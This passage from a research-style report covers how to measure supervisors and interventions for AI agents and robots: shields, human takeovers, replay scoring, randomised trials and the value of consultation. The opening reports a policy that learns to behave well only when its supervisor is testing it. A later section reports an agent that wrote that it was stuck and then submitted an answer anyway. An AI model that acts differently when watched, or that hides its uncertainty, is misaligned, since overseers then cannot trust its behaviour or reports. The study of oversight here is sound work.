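| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 10% | 0.6 |
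| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 0% | 2.7 |
| (Honest policy) | Reality | Completes | Completes | 0% | 1.8 |

Q-learning values each option as if the agent will be free to take the best action next. Its estimates therefore don't account for the supervisor, and the agent keeps trying to exploit the flaw. Empirical Sarsa bases its estimates on the actions that actually follow, so the agent learns that entering reality usually ends badly, and it stays where there is no supervision. Evolution strategies compare whole policies by their total score and find one that behaves well only when the supervisor is testing it.

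The supervisor never intervenes against the honest policy or the deceptive one, so the intervention rate can't be used to distinguish them. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning is arguably preferable here despite its very poor score, because its constant attempts to exploit the flaw make the flaw obvious.

Robots with shields can have trouble learning from interventions. Suppose a shield limits a car to 30 miles an hour. Proposals of 35 and 90 both result in 30 and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor 35. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the square of the correction, which would be 25 units for the first proposal and 3,600 for the second. In their experiments with one algorithm, penalties clearly improved performance at balancing a pendulum and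 a quadrotor, but slightly reduced it in a navigation task where the shortest route runs close to obstacles.

A shield can also intervene by degrees. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoSafe, which mixes the policy's action with a safe one and gives the safe action more weight as the risk rises, so that the policy still gets a useful learning signal. Counting interventions makes little sense for such a system, because the safe action can have a small influence on many steps. A better measure is the average weight on the safe action, calculated in the same way as the weight of advice.

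Whether a policy should learn to avoid interventions depends on whether the shield will stay on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy can reach the best safe performance without taking safety into account, provided the shield prevents every violation, restricts the policy as little as possible, and remains in place after training. A policy trained this way may keep proposing forbidden actions indefinitely, since the shield makes them harmless. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), by contrast, robots that train and operate with the same shield learn to avoid unnecessary overrides. *FAITH* (2026) reports that a policy earned less reward when its training left out the shield's effects, because it didn't adapt to them.

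If the shield will be removed, for example because it needs too much computing power, the policy has to learn to be safe without it. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, treat each intervention during training as the end of the run, with a penalty. They prove a limit on how much reward the resulting policy can lose compared with the best safe policy:

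loss ≤ 2P / (1 − γ) + ε

P is the probability that the shield would ever override the best policy. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count, and ε is how far the training falls short of a perfect solution. If each step earns between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the highest possible total is 100. The loss is then at most 2 points plus ε if P is 1%, and at most 20 plus ε if P is 10%. An overly strict shield can reduce performance even after its removal, because it kept the policy from exploring good options.

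### When people take over from robots

A shield usually replaces one action at a time, but a person who takes the controls may keep them for many steps. Suppose that, over 1,000 steps each, a person takes over one robot once for 200 steps and a second robot ten times for five steps each. Counting takeovers makes the second robot look ten times as dependent on help, but a person controls it for 5% of the steps, compared with 20% for the first. A study should report both the number of takeovers and the share of steps under human control.

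Success rates are also hard to interpret if a person helped. Suppose a robot attempts to load a dishwasher 100 times while someone stands ready to take over. The person takes over in 30 attempts, and 95 attempts succeed, including all 70 in which the robot worked alone. The robot's unaided success rate could be anywhere from 70% to 100%, because without help it might have succeeded in none, some or all of the other 30. To find out, researchers have to run the robot with nobody stepping in, at least in simulation or with unbreakable dishes.

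Robots can learn from takeovers because the person demonstrates what to do in the situations the robot gets into. If the takeover rate falls from one round of training to the next, the robot has probably improved, but the person may also have grown more trusting or more tired. The person's expectations, which MILE takes into account, can change even if the robot doesn't. A stable success rate with fewer takeovers is better evidence of learning than a falling takeover rate alone, especially if a new supervisor gets the same result.

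When the robot chooses the moment to hand over control, the intervention rate may reflect a setting instead of the robot's skill. For example, if designers double ThriftyDAgger's limit on human effort, the robot may ask for help twice as often even though it is no worse at the task.

### California's disengagement reports

California's former rules for testing self-driving cars defined a *disengagement* as a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had detected a failure or because safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. For cars without a driver, the definition covered deactivations needed for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public. A driverless car that sent a question to a remote adviser but stayed in autonomous mode had not disengaged under this definition.

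The reports included mileage, so readers could easily rank companies by disengagements per mile. But a company could lower its rate without improving its cars. Suppose two companies test identical cars on the same streets for 10,000 miles. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, and they do so 20 times. The other tells them to wait until a collision seems likely, and they take over twice. The second company's rate is one-tenth of the first's, although its testing is more dangerous.

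A company that tests in a crowded city centre will usually have more takeovers per mile than one that drives on quiet suburban roads. Testing new software also usually raises the rate. Some fleets drive too few miles to give a meaningful rate. If a car completes 1,000 miles without a disengagement, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as one every 330 miles.

The rules now in force cover only takeovers after a malfunction or degradation. They leave out many precautionary takeovers, so companies with cautious drivers should no longer look so much worse. But they may also leave out some important takeovers. If the software works as designed but misjudges a cyclist's speed, and the driver brakes, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The new counts can't be compared with the old ones, so a fall in reported takeovers after the change wouldn't show that the cars had become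 safer.

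## Measuring a supervisor's effect by replaying the same situation

The refund shop can assess each changed decision separately, because every claim has a right answer and one claim doesn't affect the next. Changed decisions are harder to assess in long tasks. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database. It plans to copy the records and then fix the dates, but at step 12 a supervisor makes it fix the dates first. From then on the agent meets different errors, makes different choices and finishes at a different step. The company can't tell from the log whether the change helped, because the agent did the task only once.

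Comparing tasks that had an intervention with tasks that didn't can give a misleading estimate of the supervisor's effect. Suppose the agent alone completes 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and a supervisor that steps in only on hard tasks raises their completion rate to 50%. The completion rate will be 50% for tasks with an intervention and 90% for tasks without one, so the supervisor will appear to do harm even though it helped.

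The effect of a changed decision is the difference in expected outcome between two ways of continuing from the same state:

effect = E[Y | s, a′] − E[Y | s, a]

Here, s is the state just before the decision, a is the base policy's action, and a′ is the supervisor's replacement. Y is the outcome, for example 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. The formula uses expected values, which are averages over many runs, because the agent's choices may involve chance.

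The effect also depends on who acts afterwards. Correcting a mistake at step 12 may help a lot if the agent then works alone, but very little if the supervisor would have caught the same mistake at step 13.

### Restoring the state and trying both actions

*Replay* estimates this effect by restoring the state and continuing the task from there with each action. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses it to test how well language models correct other agents' mistakes. The agents do office work for a simulated online retailer, such as compensating customers for late deliveries. A program checks to the cent whether the retailer's final records match what the task required, so nobody has to judge whether a run succeeded.

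Scoring one correction takes four steps:

1. The software repeats every recorded action up to the chosen step and checks that each one gives exactly the same result as before.
2. It carries out the replacement action instead of the agent's own.
3. The same agent continues alone to the end of the task. The software runs this continuation five times.
4. The software restores the state again, carries out the agent's own action, and lets the agent continue another five times. This is the *placebo*.

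The score, which Canale and Soulis call *causal repair*, is the difference between the two success rates in percentage points:

causal repair = successes with the replacement / 5 − successes with the placebo / 5

The placebo is necessary because an agent that failed once may succeed on a second try with no help. When Canale and Soulis restored failed runs at random steps and replayed the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. A supervisor that changed nothing would be credited with those successes if there were no placebo, but its score with the placebo was −0.6 points, or about zero.

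The supervisor can replace only one action, and the software removes or shortens any free text in it, so the supervisor can't give the agent a set of instructions. The score therefore measures the value of replacing one action. It doesn't cover written advice, which could be worth more because it can affect many later steps.

In one task, an agent paid a customer a series of refunds for late deliveries, sent an e-mail at step 43 and declared the task complete at step 44. The run failed because the e-mail was incomplete. Canale and Soulis showed the run to 13 models, told them that it had failed, and asked each for one replacement action:

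| Replacement | Models | Successes with replacement | Successes with placebo | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different e-mail at step 43 | 7 | 5/5 | 1/5 | +80 |
| A different e-mail at step 43 | 2 | 4/5 | 1/5 | +60 |
| Looking up an order at step 34 | 2 | 3/5 | 0/5 | +60 |
| Looking up another order at step 34 | 1 | 1/5 | 0/5 | +20 |
| A larger refund at step 42 | 1 | 0/5 | 3/5 | −60 |

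The placebo changes how the replacements compare. An e-mail that led to four successes and an order lookup that led to three both score +60, because the agent sometimes recovered on its own from step 43 but never from step 34. The larger refund seems to have been harmful, not merely useless, because it never led to success, while the agent succeeded three times out of five when left to make its original refund.

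Five continuations are too few to be sure about a single replacement. If the two refunds were equally good and three of the ten continuations succeeded, all three would be on the placebo side by chance one time in 12. Averages over many runs are more reliable. The 13 models averaged between +32 and +51 points over 62 failed runs, but no difference between two models was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

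### Similar intervention counts, different effects

Canale and Soulis also tested five models as live supervisors. Each supervisor followed a recorded run and saw every irreversible action, such as a refund or an e-mail, before the agent carried it out. It could let the action go ahead or, once per run, replace it. It didn't know whether the run would fail. Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success.

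| Supervisor | Interventions on 62 failing runs | Average effect on failing runs | False alarms on 25 succeeding runs | Net score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | +45.5 | 2 | +29.1 (21 to 38) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | +43.5 | 3 | +27.5 (19 to 36) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 | +35.5 | 1 | +21.7 (14 to 30) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 | +32.9 | 8 | +19.7 (12 to 28) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | +30.6 | 3 | +18.1 (11 to 26) |

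All five supervisors intervened on nearly every failing run. The best one intervened on the fewest, but its interventions had about one and a half times the effect of the weakest one's.

The weakest supervisor, GPT-6.1 Sol, was good at explaining failures afterwards. When it saw the same 62 runs in full and knew they had failed, its corrections averaged +45.2 points, 14.5 more than its live ones. The other three models that did both jobs showed no clear gap between their live and after-the-fact corrections. In 81% of its live interventions on failing runs, GPT-6.1 Sol made the agent read something, such as a policy or an order, instead of redoing the action in question. The other supervisors did this 41% to 48% of the time. An agent that has just read the right document can still make the same mistake. GPT-6.1 Sol also tended to step in earlier than the others.

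A false alarm here is an intervention on a run that was going to succeed. The false alarms did no measurable harm, because the agent usually finished the task anyway. The net score charges 5 points for every intervention, needed or not, and averages over all 87 runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, intervened 61 times and had an average effect of +0.8 on the succeeding runs:

net score = (62 × 45.5 + 25 × 0.8 − 61 × 5) / 87 = +29.1

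The supervisors can't be fully ranked by their net scores. Only three of the ten pairwise differences were statistically significant, and the top two supervisors were too close to separate. The order stayed the same, however, when Canale and Soulis changed the charge to 0, 10 or 20 points.

The scores also depend on the mix of runs. Seven in ten were heading for failure, and Canale and Soulis had selected failures that the agent tended to repeat. If only one in ten were heading for failure, the same effects and false alarm rates would give Gemini 3.8 Flash a net score of about +4 instead of +29. All the runs come from one simulated workplace, and one model produced 41 of the 62 failures.

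### Interventions that only look useful

A robot that waits behind a pedestrian will usually get moving again because the pedestrian walks on, but a supervisor that ordered the wait will seem to have solved the problem. Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson (2026) met this difficulty in *Teaching a Tree to Recover*, where a supervisor could tell a simulated warehouse robot to wait, plan a new route or call a person. Almost every wait scored well when the score was based on whether the robot made progress afterwards.

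They therefore replayed each situation with "continue" in place of the intervention. They labelled the intervention *needed* if the robot failed or arrived clearly later in the replay, *unnecessary* if it arrived at about the same time, and *harmful* if it arrived clearly sooner or succeeded where it had originally failed. Most of the waits were unnecessary or harmful, and the system used these labels to drop the rule that ordered waiting.

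Two supervisors, one using hand-written rules and the other using rules learned from a language model, brought 197 and about 198 of 200 runs to the right ending, but the first intervened 353 times and the second about 552 times. The replay labels also help explain this difference. With the hand-written rules, 67% of interventions were labelled as needed, compared with 41% with the learned rules. By these shares, both supervisors made a little over 200 needed interventions, and most of the learned supervisor's extra ones only added time.

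Replay in robotics is rarely exact. The robot's controller had a time limit for each calculation, so it could choose a slightly different movement if the computer was busy. Ceder and colleagues compared each replay with the original recording and discarded the label if the two had diverged before the intervention. Nobody can restore the original situation on a public road, but a company can simulate it. Ceder and colleagues mention that Waymo has simulated how its self-driving cars would have carried on if nobody had taken over. Such a simulation could identify takeovers that made no difference, which California's disengagement reports couldn't do, but its results depend on how realistically the simulated traffic behaves.

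### Why single effects don't add up

A supervisor that chooses well at each step can still make the whole task go worse. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) replayed 1,036 decision points in ToolSandbox, a benchmark in which agents use software tools and talk to a simulated user. At each point they tried every permitted kind of action: asking the user, searching for information, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. After each action, the agent finished the task alone. They used the results to train a supervisor called SURE-Act, which chooses the kind of action the agent takes next.

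When SURE-Act supervised whole tasks, it overrode the agent at 93% of decision points, and the benchmark score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by 0.071. Liu and colleagues then added a stopping rule that returns control to the agent for the rest of the task once SURE-Act has proposed the same kind of action three times in a row. The intervention rate dropped to 23%, and the score was 0.034 higher than the agent's unsupervised score.

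The replays measured the effect of one intervention followed by the agent working alone. The intervention rate was 93%, so this situation rarely occurred. Measuring the effect of a supervisor that intervenes repeatedly requires running whole tasks with and without it.

Among nine ways of supervising the agent, those that intervened more often tended to score lower (correlation −0.77). Liu and colleagues caution that the intervention rate may not be the only explanation. They also tested a simple schedule that always chose the same kind of action and intervened about as often as SURE-Act with the stopping rule. SURE-Act scored 0.020 higher than the schedule, but the 95% interval ran from −0.004 to +0.044. Its choices may therefore have added little beyond the benefit of intervening less often.

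The gain of 0.034 is uncertain. Many of the tasks are variants of one another, and when Liu and colleagues allowed for this, the interval for the gain ran from −0.019 to +0.080. The supervised agent scored higher but also made critical errors, meaning irreversible actions without the required authorisation, about 2 percentage points more often.

Liu and colleagues replayed each action only once per decision point. When they repeated the whole process three times, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points. A single replay is therefore a poor guide to which action is better at any one point, although averages over many points can still be informative.

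Liu and colleagues ran into another problem on a second benchmark, where they stopped each replay after a fixed number of turns to save time. The benchmark scores any conversation that hasn't ended naturally as zero, and the only action that ended a conversation immediately was handing the user over to a person. The trained supervisor chose the handover in all 6,771 test decisions. They recognised that their cut-off had caused this and drew no conclusions about the supervisor.

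### Switching supervision on at random

Researchers cannot replay events in a courtroom or a hospital ward, and they may be unable to replay a software agent's work once it has sent e-mails to real customers. When replay is impossible, they can instead choose at random which cases have supervision. The two groups will then be alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded, so the difference between their outcomes estimates the average effect of having the supervisor available.

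This estimate includes the influence of advice that merely confirms the agent's plan, which comparisons of advice with actions miss. But it doesn't show which interventions helped, and the average effect can be good even when supervision makes some group of cases worse.

Randomising also needs far more cases than replay. Suppose the refund shop makes the reviewer available for a random 5,000 of its 10,000 claims, and accuracy is 91.5% with the reviewer and 90% without. The difference is 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 2.6. If the shop could instead see the decisions with and without the reviewer for every claim, and the reviewer corrected 210 and spoiled 60, the interval would run from about 1.2 to 1.8. Randomising would need about 12 times as many claims to match that precision, because the reviewer leaves most decisions unchanged, and those decisions add noise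 to the random comparison but no information about the reviewer.

Effects on rare harms are even harder to detect. If a supervisor halves the rate of serious accidents from 2 in 1,000 cases to 1 in 1,000, a trial would need about 23,500 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

For long tasks, it is usually better to randomise whole runs than single steps, because advice can affect later steps. Advice can also carry over between cases. If a person remembers advice from Monday's cases on Tuesday, when there is none, the trial will underestimate the effect of the advice. Assigning supervision by employee or by week reduces this problem but leaves fewer independent units to compare.

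A trial raises an ethical problem because one group goes without a supervisor that may be protecting people. It would be wrong to remove safety drivers from a random half of test cars to measure how many crashes they prevent. The refund shop could check its unsupervised claims afterwards and pay anyone it had wrongly refused, but a court can't give back time spent in jail. A trial is easier to justify when nobody knows whether the supervision helps, or when it compares two acceptable levels of supervision. The organisers should agree in advance to stop the trial if one group is clearly doing worse.

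### A trial of advice to judges

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge decided every case but saw an algorithm's recommendation only in randomly chosen ones. The trial therefore measures the effect of the algorithm's advice on human decisions. The same design would work with the roles reversed, when a person advises an automated system.

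For each newly arrested person, the judge could require cash bail or order release without payment. The algorithm recommended one or the other, based on the person's age and criminal record. A release was a mistake if the person then missed a court date or was arrested for a new offence. Cash bail was a mistake if the person would have attended every court date and avoided a new arrest without it. The court can't observe what would have happened without bail.

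Random assignment makes it possible to measure the change in mistakes anyway. Take an invented example with 1,000 cases in each group:

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released, stayed out of trouble | 600 | 595 |
| Released, got into trouble | 150 | 145 |
| Given cash bail | 250 | 260 |

Nobody knows how many people given cash bail would have stayed out of trouble. But because the groups are alike, about the same number in each would have done so if the judge had released everyone. With advice, five fewer of these people are among those released, so five more must be among those given cash bail. The advice prevented five mistaken releases and caused five needless bail decisions, which leaves the number of mistakes unchanged. In general:

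change in mistakes = change in releases that went badly − change in releases that went well

The method requires that the recommendation affects people only through the judge's decision. Someone who learned that an algorithm had rated them high-risk might behave differently, so the people arrested didn't know whether the judge had seen a recommendation. The method also assumes that recommendations in earlier cases don't influence later ones. To make that assumption more plausible, Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed only the 1,891 first arrests.

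The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and in 69.9% when the judge did not, so most of the agreement would have occurred anyway. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). The share of people given cash bail stayed at about 25%, so counting bail decisions alone would not have shown the change.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the advice made no significant difference to the rate of mistakes, whether they counted missed court dates, new offences or new violent offences. In a preprint of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) also found that the best rule was to show the recommendation only for people with high risk scores. They estimated that this would reduce mistakes by about one percentage point compared with never showing it. They analysed interim data and present the results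 as an illustration of the method, so the final results could differ.

No group in the trial had its cases decided by the algorithm alone, but the data can still be used to put bounds on how well it would have done. The algorithm recommended cash bail in 36% of cases and would have imposed it needlessly more often than the judge did. The algorithm in Angelova and colleagues' study did better than most judges, perhaps partly because they compared it with each judge at that judge's own release rate. The Dane County algorithm, by contrast, kept its own, stricter cut-off.

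## When a consultation is worth its cost

Replays and trials measure what a supervisor's involvement achieved, but an agent that can ask for advice has to estimate the benefit beforehand, because it commits to the cost before seeing the advice. It should ask when it expects the improvement in its decision to be worth more than the consultation costs.

### The value of information

Decision theorists call this expected improvement the *value of information*. Much of the theory comes from Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, and from Ronald Howard, who developed it later in the 1960s. For advice, the definition is:

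value of a consultation = expected result of the best decision after hearing the advice − expected result of the best decision without it

Suppose the refund agent estimates an 80% chance that refusing the kettle claim is right and a 20% chance that a partial refund is right. A wrong decision costs the shop £20, so refusing without asking has an expected cost of £4. The reviewer is right 90% of the time, whichever answer is correct, so following the reviewer's advice has an expected cost of £2. Consulting the reviewer is therefore worth £2, so the agent should do it if it costs 40p.

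Now suppose the agent is 95% sure that refusing is right. If the reviewer recommended a partial refund, the agent's confidence in refusing should fall only to 68%, so it should refuse whatever the reviewer recommends. The consultation can't change the decision and has no value for it, even though the agent has a one in 20 chance of being wrong. (The advice might still help with later claims, for example if the agent learns that the deadline doesn't apply to damage in transit.)

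When the agent is 80% sure, there is a 74% chance that the reviewer will confirm the refusal, so about three quarters of such consultations leave the decision unchanged. It would be a mistake to read the log afterwards and count those as wasted money, because the agent couldn't have known which ones they would be, and the average consultation was worth five times its price. Raiffa and Schlaifer call this calculation *preposterior analysis*. It averages over every answer the reviewer might give, before anyone has heard it. By the same reasoning, a consultation that corrects a mistake may still not have been worth its price, given what the agent knew beforehand.

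The calculation needs a common unit for the price of advice and the cost of a mistake. If a mistake also causes annoyance that has no obvious price, Raiffa and Schlaifer suggest estimating how much the decision-maker would pay to avoid that annoyance. They also stress that the decision to gather information depends heavily on the decision-maker's prior beliefs. An agent that is 95% sure when it shouldn't be will skip consultations it needs.

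*Sequential Decisions*, a set of lecture slides, gives a theorem that it is better to wait for evidence if the evidence is free and might change the decision. The theorem assumes that the decision-maker gives the evidence exactly the weight it deserves. The refund agent doesn't do this. It gave way on 71% of the disagreements where only its own first choice was right, so even free advice can harm an agent like this.

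Feng, Huang and Poria (2026), in *BaRe-Mem*, include this harm in the decision to consult. In their system, a language model can draw on answers from six other models, and a memory estimates how reliable each one is on similar questions. If T is the estimated reliability of the best available advice, then:

advantage of consulting = T × (accuracy with reliable advice − accuracy alone) − (1 − T) × accuracy lost to unreliable advice

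Suppose a model is right 70% of the time alone and 90% with reliable advice, and unreliable advice lowers its accuracy by 20 percentage points. It should consult if T, the probability that the advice is reliable, is above 50%. If the model were right 80% of the time alone and the other figures stayed the same, reliable advice would add only 10 points, so T would have to be above 67%.

Feng, Huang and Poria tested BaRe-Mem on difficult questions while replacing more and more of the advice with convincing wrong answers. As the share replaced rose from none to all, the model Qwen3-14B went from consulting on 90% of questions to 21%. Its accuracy fell from 76.1% to 68.6%, still above the 66.5% it achieved alone. When it had to consult every time and had no reliability estimates, its accuracy fell to 50.6%. However, BaRe-Mem examines the advisers' answers before it decides whether to "consult",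 so its consultation figures are closer to an adoption rate. The method protects against bad advice but doesn't reduce how often advisers are asked.

### Chow's rule

Engineers who built early pattern-recognition systems faced a similar choice. A machine that reads handwritten postcodes can guess at an unclear one or pass the envelope to a person. *Chow's rule*, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gives the best policy, which is to decline to answer when the probability of the likeliest answer is below a threshold. When every mistake costs the same, the threshold is:

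threshold = 1 − cost of declining / cost of a mistake

If a consultation cost 40p and always produced the right answer, and a mistake cost £20, the refund agent should ask whenever it was less than 98% sure. If the reviewer were wrong 10% of the time, reviewer mistakes would add an expected £2 to each consultation. The total expected cost would then be £2.40, and the agent should ask only when it was less than 88% sure.

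The 1970 paper also shows that one can work out the error rate from how often the system declines at each threshold. If raising the threshold from 90% to 91% makes the agent ask about 100 more claims, it was between 90% and 91% sure of each, so it would have got nine or ten of them wrong. Adding up these estimates across thresholds gives the total number of errors without checking any answers. This works only if the agent's confidence is accurate.

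Chow's rule also uses the same cost of declining for every case. That is reasonable if the person who takes over can read any postcode, but some refund claims may be as hard for the reviewer as for the agent.

### Average and marginal consultations

The refund agent's 2,000 consultations produced a net gain of 150 correct claims, or one for every 13 consultations. The shop could also make the agent ask about the other 8,000 claims. Judging from the random audit, the reviewer would disagree with the agent on about 240 of them. If the agent followed 75% of that advice, as it did before, it would change 180 decisions. If each change again produced a net gain of half a correct claim, the total gain would be 90 correct claims, or one for every 89 consultations.

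| Claims | Consultations | Net gain | Consultations per claim gained | Value per consultation, at £20 a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the agent asks about now | 2,000 | 150 | 13 | £1.50 |
| The rest | 8,000 | 90 | 89 | 22.5p |
| All claims | 10,000 | 240 | 42 | 48p |

If the price is 40p, the shop does better with 2,000 consultations than by asking about all 10,000 claims. The extra 8,000 consultations would cost £3,200 and bring in only £1,800, reducing the shop's net gain from £2,200 to £800. This loss doesn't show in the average, because the average consultation across all 10,000 claims still brings in 48p, more than its price.

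To decide whether to expand consultation, the shop has to compare the price with the value of the additional consultations, not with the average value. *Meeting 12*, a set of lecture slides on the value of information, gives the general rule that the best amount of information is the one that maximizes total value minus total cost. For the shop, this means asking about the most promising claims first and stopping when the next consultation would bring in less than it costs. That point might come before 2,000 consultations, because the £1.50 is itself an average and some of those consultations may be worth very little.

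Across the audit's confidence interval, the additional consultations would be worth between 14p and 37p each, still less than 40p. The assumption that each change would bring the same benefit is harder to defend. The agent is presumably right more often on claims it doesn't ask about, so a larger share of the reviewer's disagreements there could be the reviewer's own mistakes. The shop can check who was right in the audit's 15 disagreements, but it would want a larger audit before relying on the result.

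If the reviewer's time is limited, the fee for a consultation may understate its full cost, because one consultation can displace a more valuable one. Suppose each consultation is billed at 40p and the reviewer can handle only 1,000 claims. A consultation worth £1 is then a poor use of the reviewer's time if it displaces one worth £3, even though both are worth more than the fee.

### Risk of failure and benefit from help

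Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Calibration Is Not Control* that the estimated risk of failure is the wrong quantity for deciding when to ask for help, though many systems ask when it is high. Suppose the refund agent has an 80% chance of getting each of two claims wrong. One depends on a rule about damage in transit that the reviewer knows. The other depends on a courier's record that no longer exists, so the reviewer would be guessing too. Consulting the reviewer is likely to help only with the first claim, even though the risk is the same for both.

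In their notation, h is everything that has happened in the task so far, and U is the final result minus costs. The two quantities are:

risk of failure = Pr(U ≤ 0 if the agent continues alone, given h)

benefit from intervention = E[U if someone intervenes, given h] − E[U if the agent continues alone, given h]

The risk of failure depends only on what happens if the agent continues, but the benefit of consulting also depends on what the helper can do from that point.

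A common way to improve a risk score is to *calibrate* it, so that the agent fails in about 70% of the cases with a score of 70%. Most calibration methods change the scores without changing the order of the cases. If the two refund claims had the same score before calibration, they will have the same score afterwards, and no threshold can separate them. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, calibration reduced the average error of a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but the decisions based on it did not improve.

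Zhang and colleagues measured the difference in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They used replay to find out what would happen at the same point in a task if a small language model continued, handed over to an expert or gave up. They then trained a simple model to predict one outcome from 26 features of the situation, and chose an action by comparing the prediction with two thresholds. *Regret* is how far the chosen action's result fell short of the best available one, averaged over all the situations. Only the outcome that the model learned to predict changed between these versions:

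| What the model learned to predict | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent would fail alone | 0.513 |
| How well the agent would do alone | 0.451 |
| How much better the expert would do than the agent | 0.152 |
| Whether the expert would succeed | 0.124 |
| How well the expert would do | 0.094 |

Predicting the expert's result instead of the agent's failure removed about four fifths of the regret. When the risk score was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of situations and giving up was best in 48%, so a high score didn't show which to choose. Predicting the expert's advantage over the agent did slightly worse than predicting the expert's result, probably because the advantage can't show when to give up. An expert who would do badly may still do better than the agent. Predicting the expert's and the agent's results separately gave the lowest regret, 0.069.

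In a live test on 300 new tasks, GPT-5.4 was the stronger model that could take over. A controller that relied on the risk of failure handed over 48% of tasks, and 37% of tasks succeeded. A controller trained on the results of intervening handed over 35%, and 45% succeeded. When every task was handed over, 40% succeeded, so the second controller did better with about a third as many handovers.

The live test compared complete controllers, so unlike the earlier experiment, it doesn't isolate the effect of the training label. The better controller may have gained partly from giving up at the right time. A success scored 1 point and a failure scored −1, with small deductions for handovers and steps, while giving up at the start scored 0. The better controller averaged 0.03 points, barely more than an agent that always gave up at the start.

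The gains were much smaller elsewhere. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of science experiments, regret fell from 0.245 to 0.169. It fell by 0.029 on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, and by 0.019 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several sources. The HotpotQA drop could be due to chance. The help on both of these was the same model checking its own answer, so there may have been little benefit to predict. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the check with the correct answer. With a fixed controller, the gain rose from 0.028 to 0.127 on GSM8K, but only from 0.043 to 0.052 on HotpotQA. Weak help seems to have limited the gain on GSM8K, while on HotpotQA the risk score may already have been a good enough guide.

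If help always works, the benefit depends only on how likely the agent is to fail, so a risk-based rule such as Chow's is sufficient. Predicting the benefit separately matters more when the helper can rescue only some failing tasks. It also requires more data, because it needs outcomes both with and without help. Trying both roughly doubled the resources needed to complete each recorded task in ALFWorld. In a separate set of tests, however, Zhang and colleagues kept 92% of the gain with a quarter of the extra runs by choosing the most uncertain cases.

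### Scoring an agent's questions with Ask-F1

A score for how well an agent asks for help has to penalise both asking unnecessary questions and failing to ask necessary ones. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) takes programming and database tasks and removes or obscures three to five pieces of information that the agent needs. For example, the agent might have to find the number of "quick pit stops" in a database without being told what counts as "quick". The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions. The colleague supplies the missing information if a question is about one of these gaps and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

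The benchmark's main score, *Ask-F1*, combines two shares:

precision = relevant questions / all questions

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves four of five gaps but asks 50 questions, only four of them relevant, has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 14.5%, well below the ordinary average of 44%, because Ask-F1 stays low if either recall or precision is low. An agent that resolved the same four gaps with five questions would score 80%.

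Elfeki and colleagues published these results for database tasks in April 2026. A model completes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Tasks completed when it has to ask | Tasks completed with full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 15% | 25% | 18.8% | 5% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 23% | 38% | 28.7% | 17% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 47% | 52.7% | 34% | 89% |
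| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 61.8% | 62.0% | 38% | 91% |

The GPT models usually failed to detect missing information and continued with a wrong assumption. Gemini detected more gaps, but its questions were broader and less relevant. Claude often wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. On programming tasks, no model resolved more than half of the gaps, and only 28% of Claude's questions were relevant.

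Agents can't solve this by asking everything at the start, because many gaps become apparent only during the work. Claude resolved 63% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had just the task description.

In May 2026, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in the companies' own coding tools and found that they still had trouble. With default settings, they rarely asked questions. Codex with GPT-5.5 completed 7% of tasks, but 53% after the researchers added forceful instructions to ask, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Similar instructions brought Claude Code with Opus 4.7 to only 12%. It responded better to a rule against inferring missing requirements from existing code. Asking more often clearly helped Codex here, but every task in the benchmark has gaps that the agent can't fill by guessing. On fully specified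 tasks, the same instructions might produce several useless questions per task.

Ask-F1 also leaves out how much questions and mistakes cost. Suppose that in another job each question costs £2 and each unresolved gap costs £100. The agent that asked 50 questions and resolved four of the five gaps would cost £200. An agent that asks one relevant question and leaves four gaps unresolved would cost £402, but its Ask-F1 would be 33% (100% precision and 20% recall), more than twice the cheaper agent's score.

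The formula gives every gap the same weight, whether it concerns the colour of a button or who can delete customer accounts. It also counts repeated questions as relevant, so an agent that asked the same useful question ten times would still have a precision of 100%.

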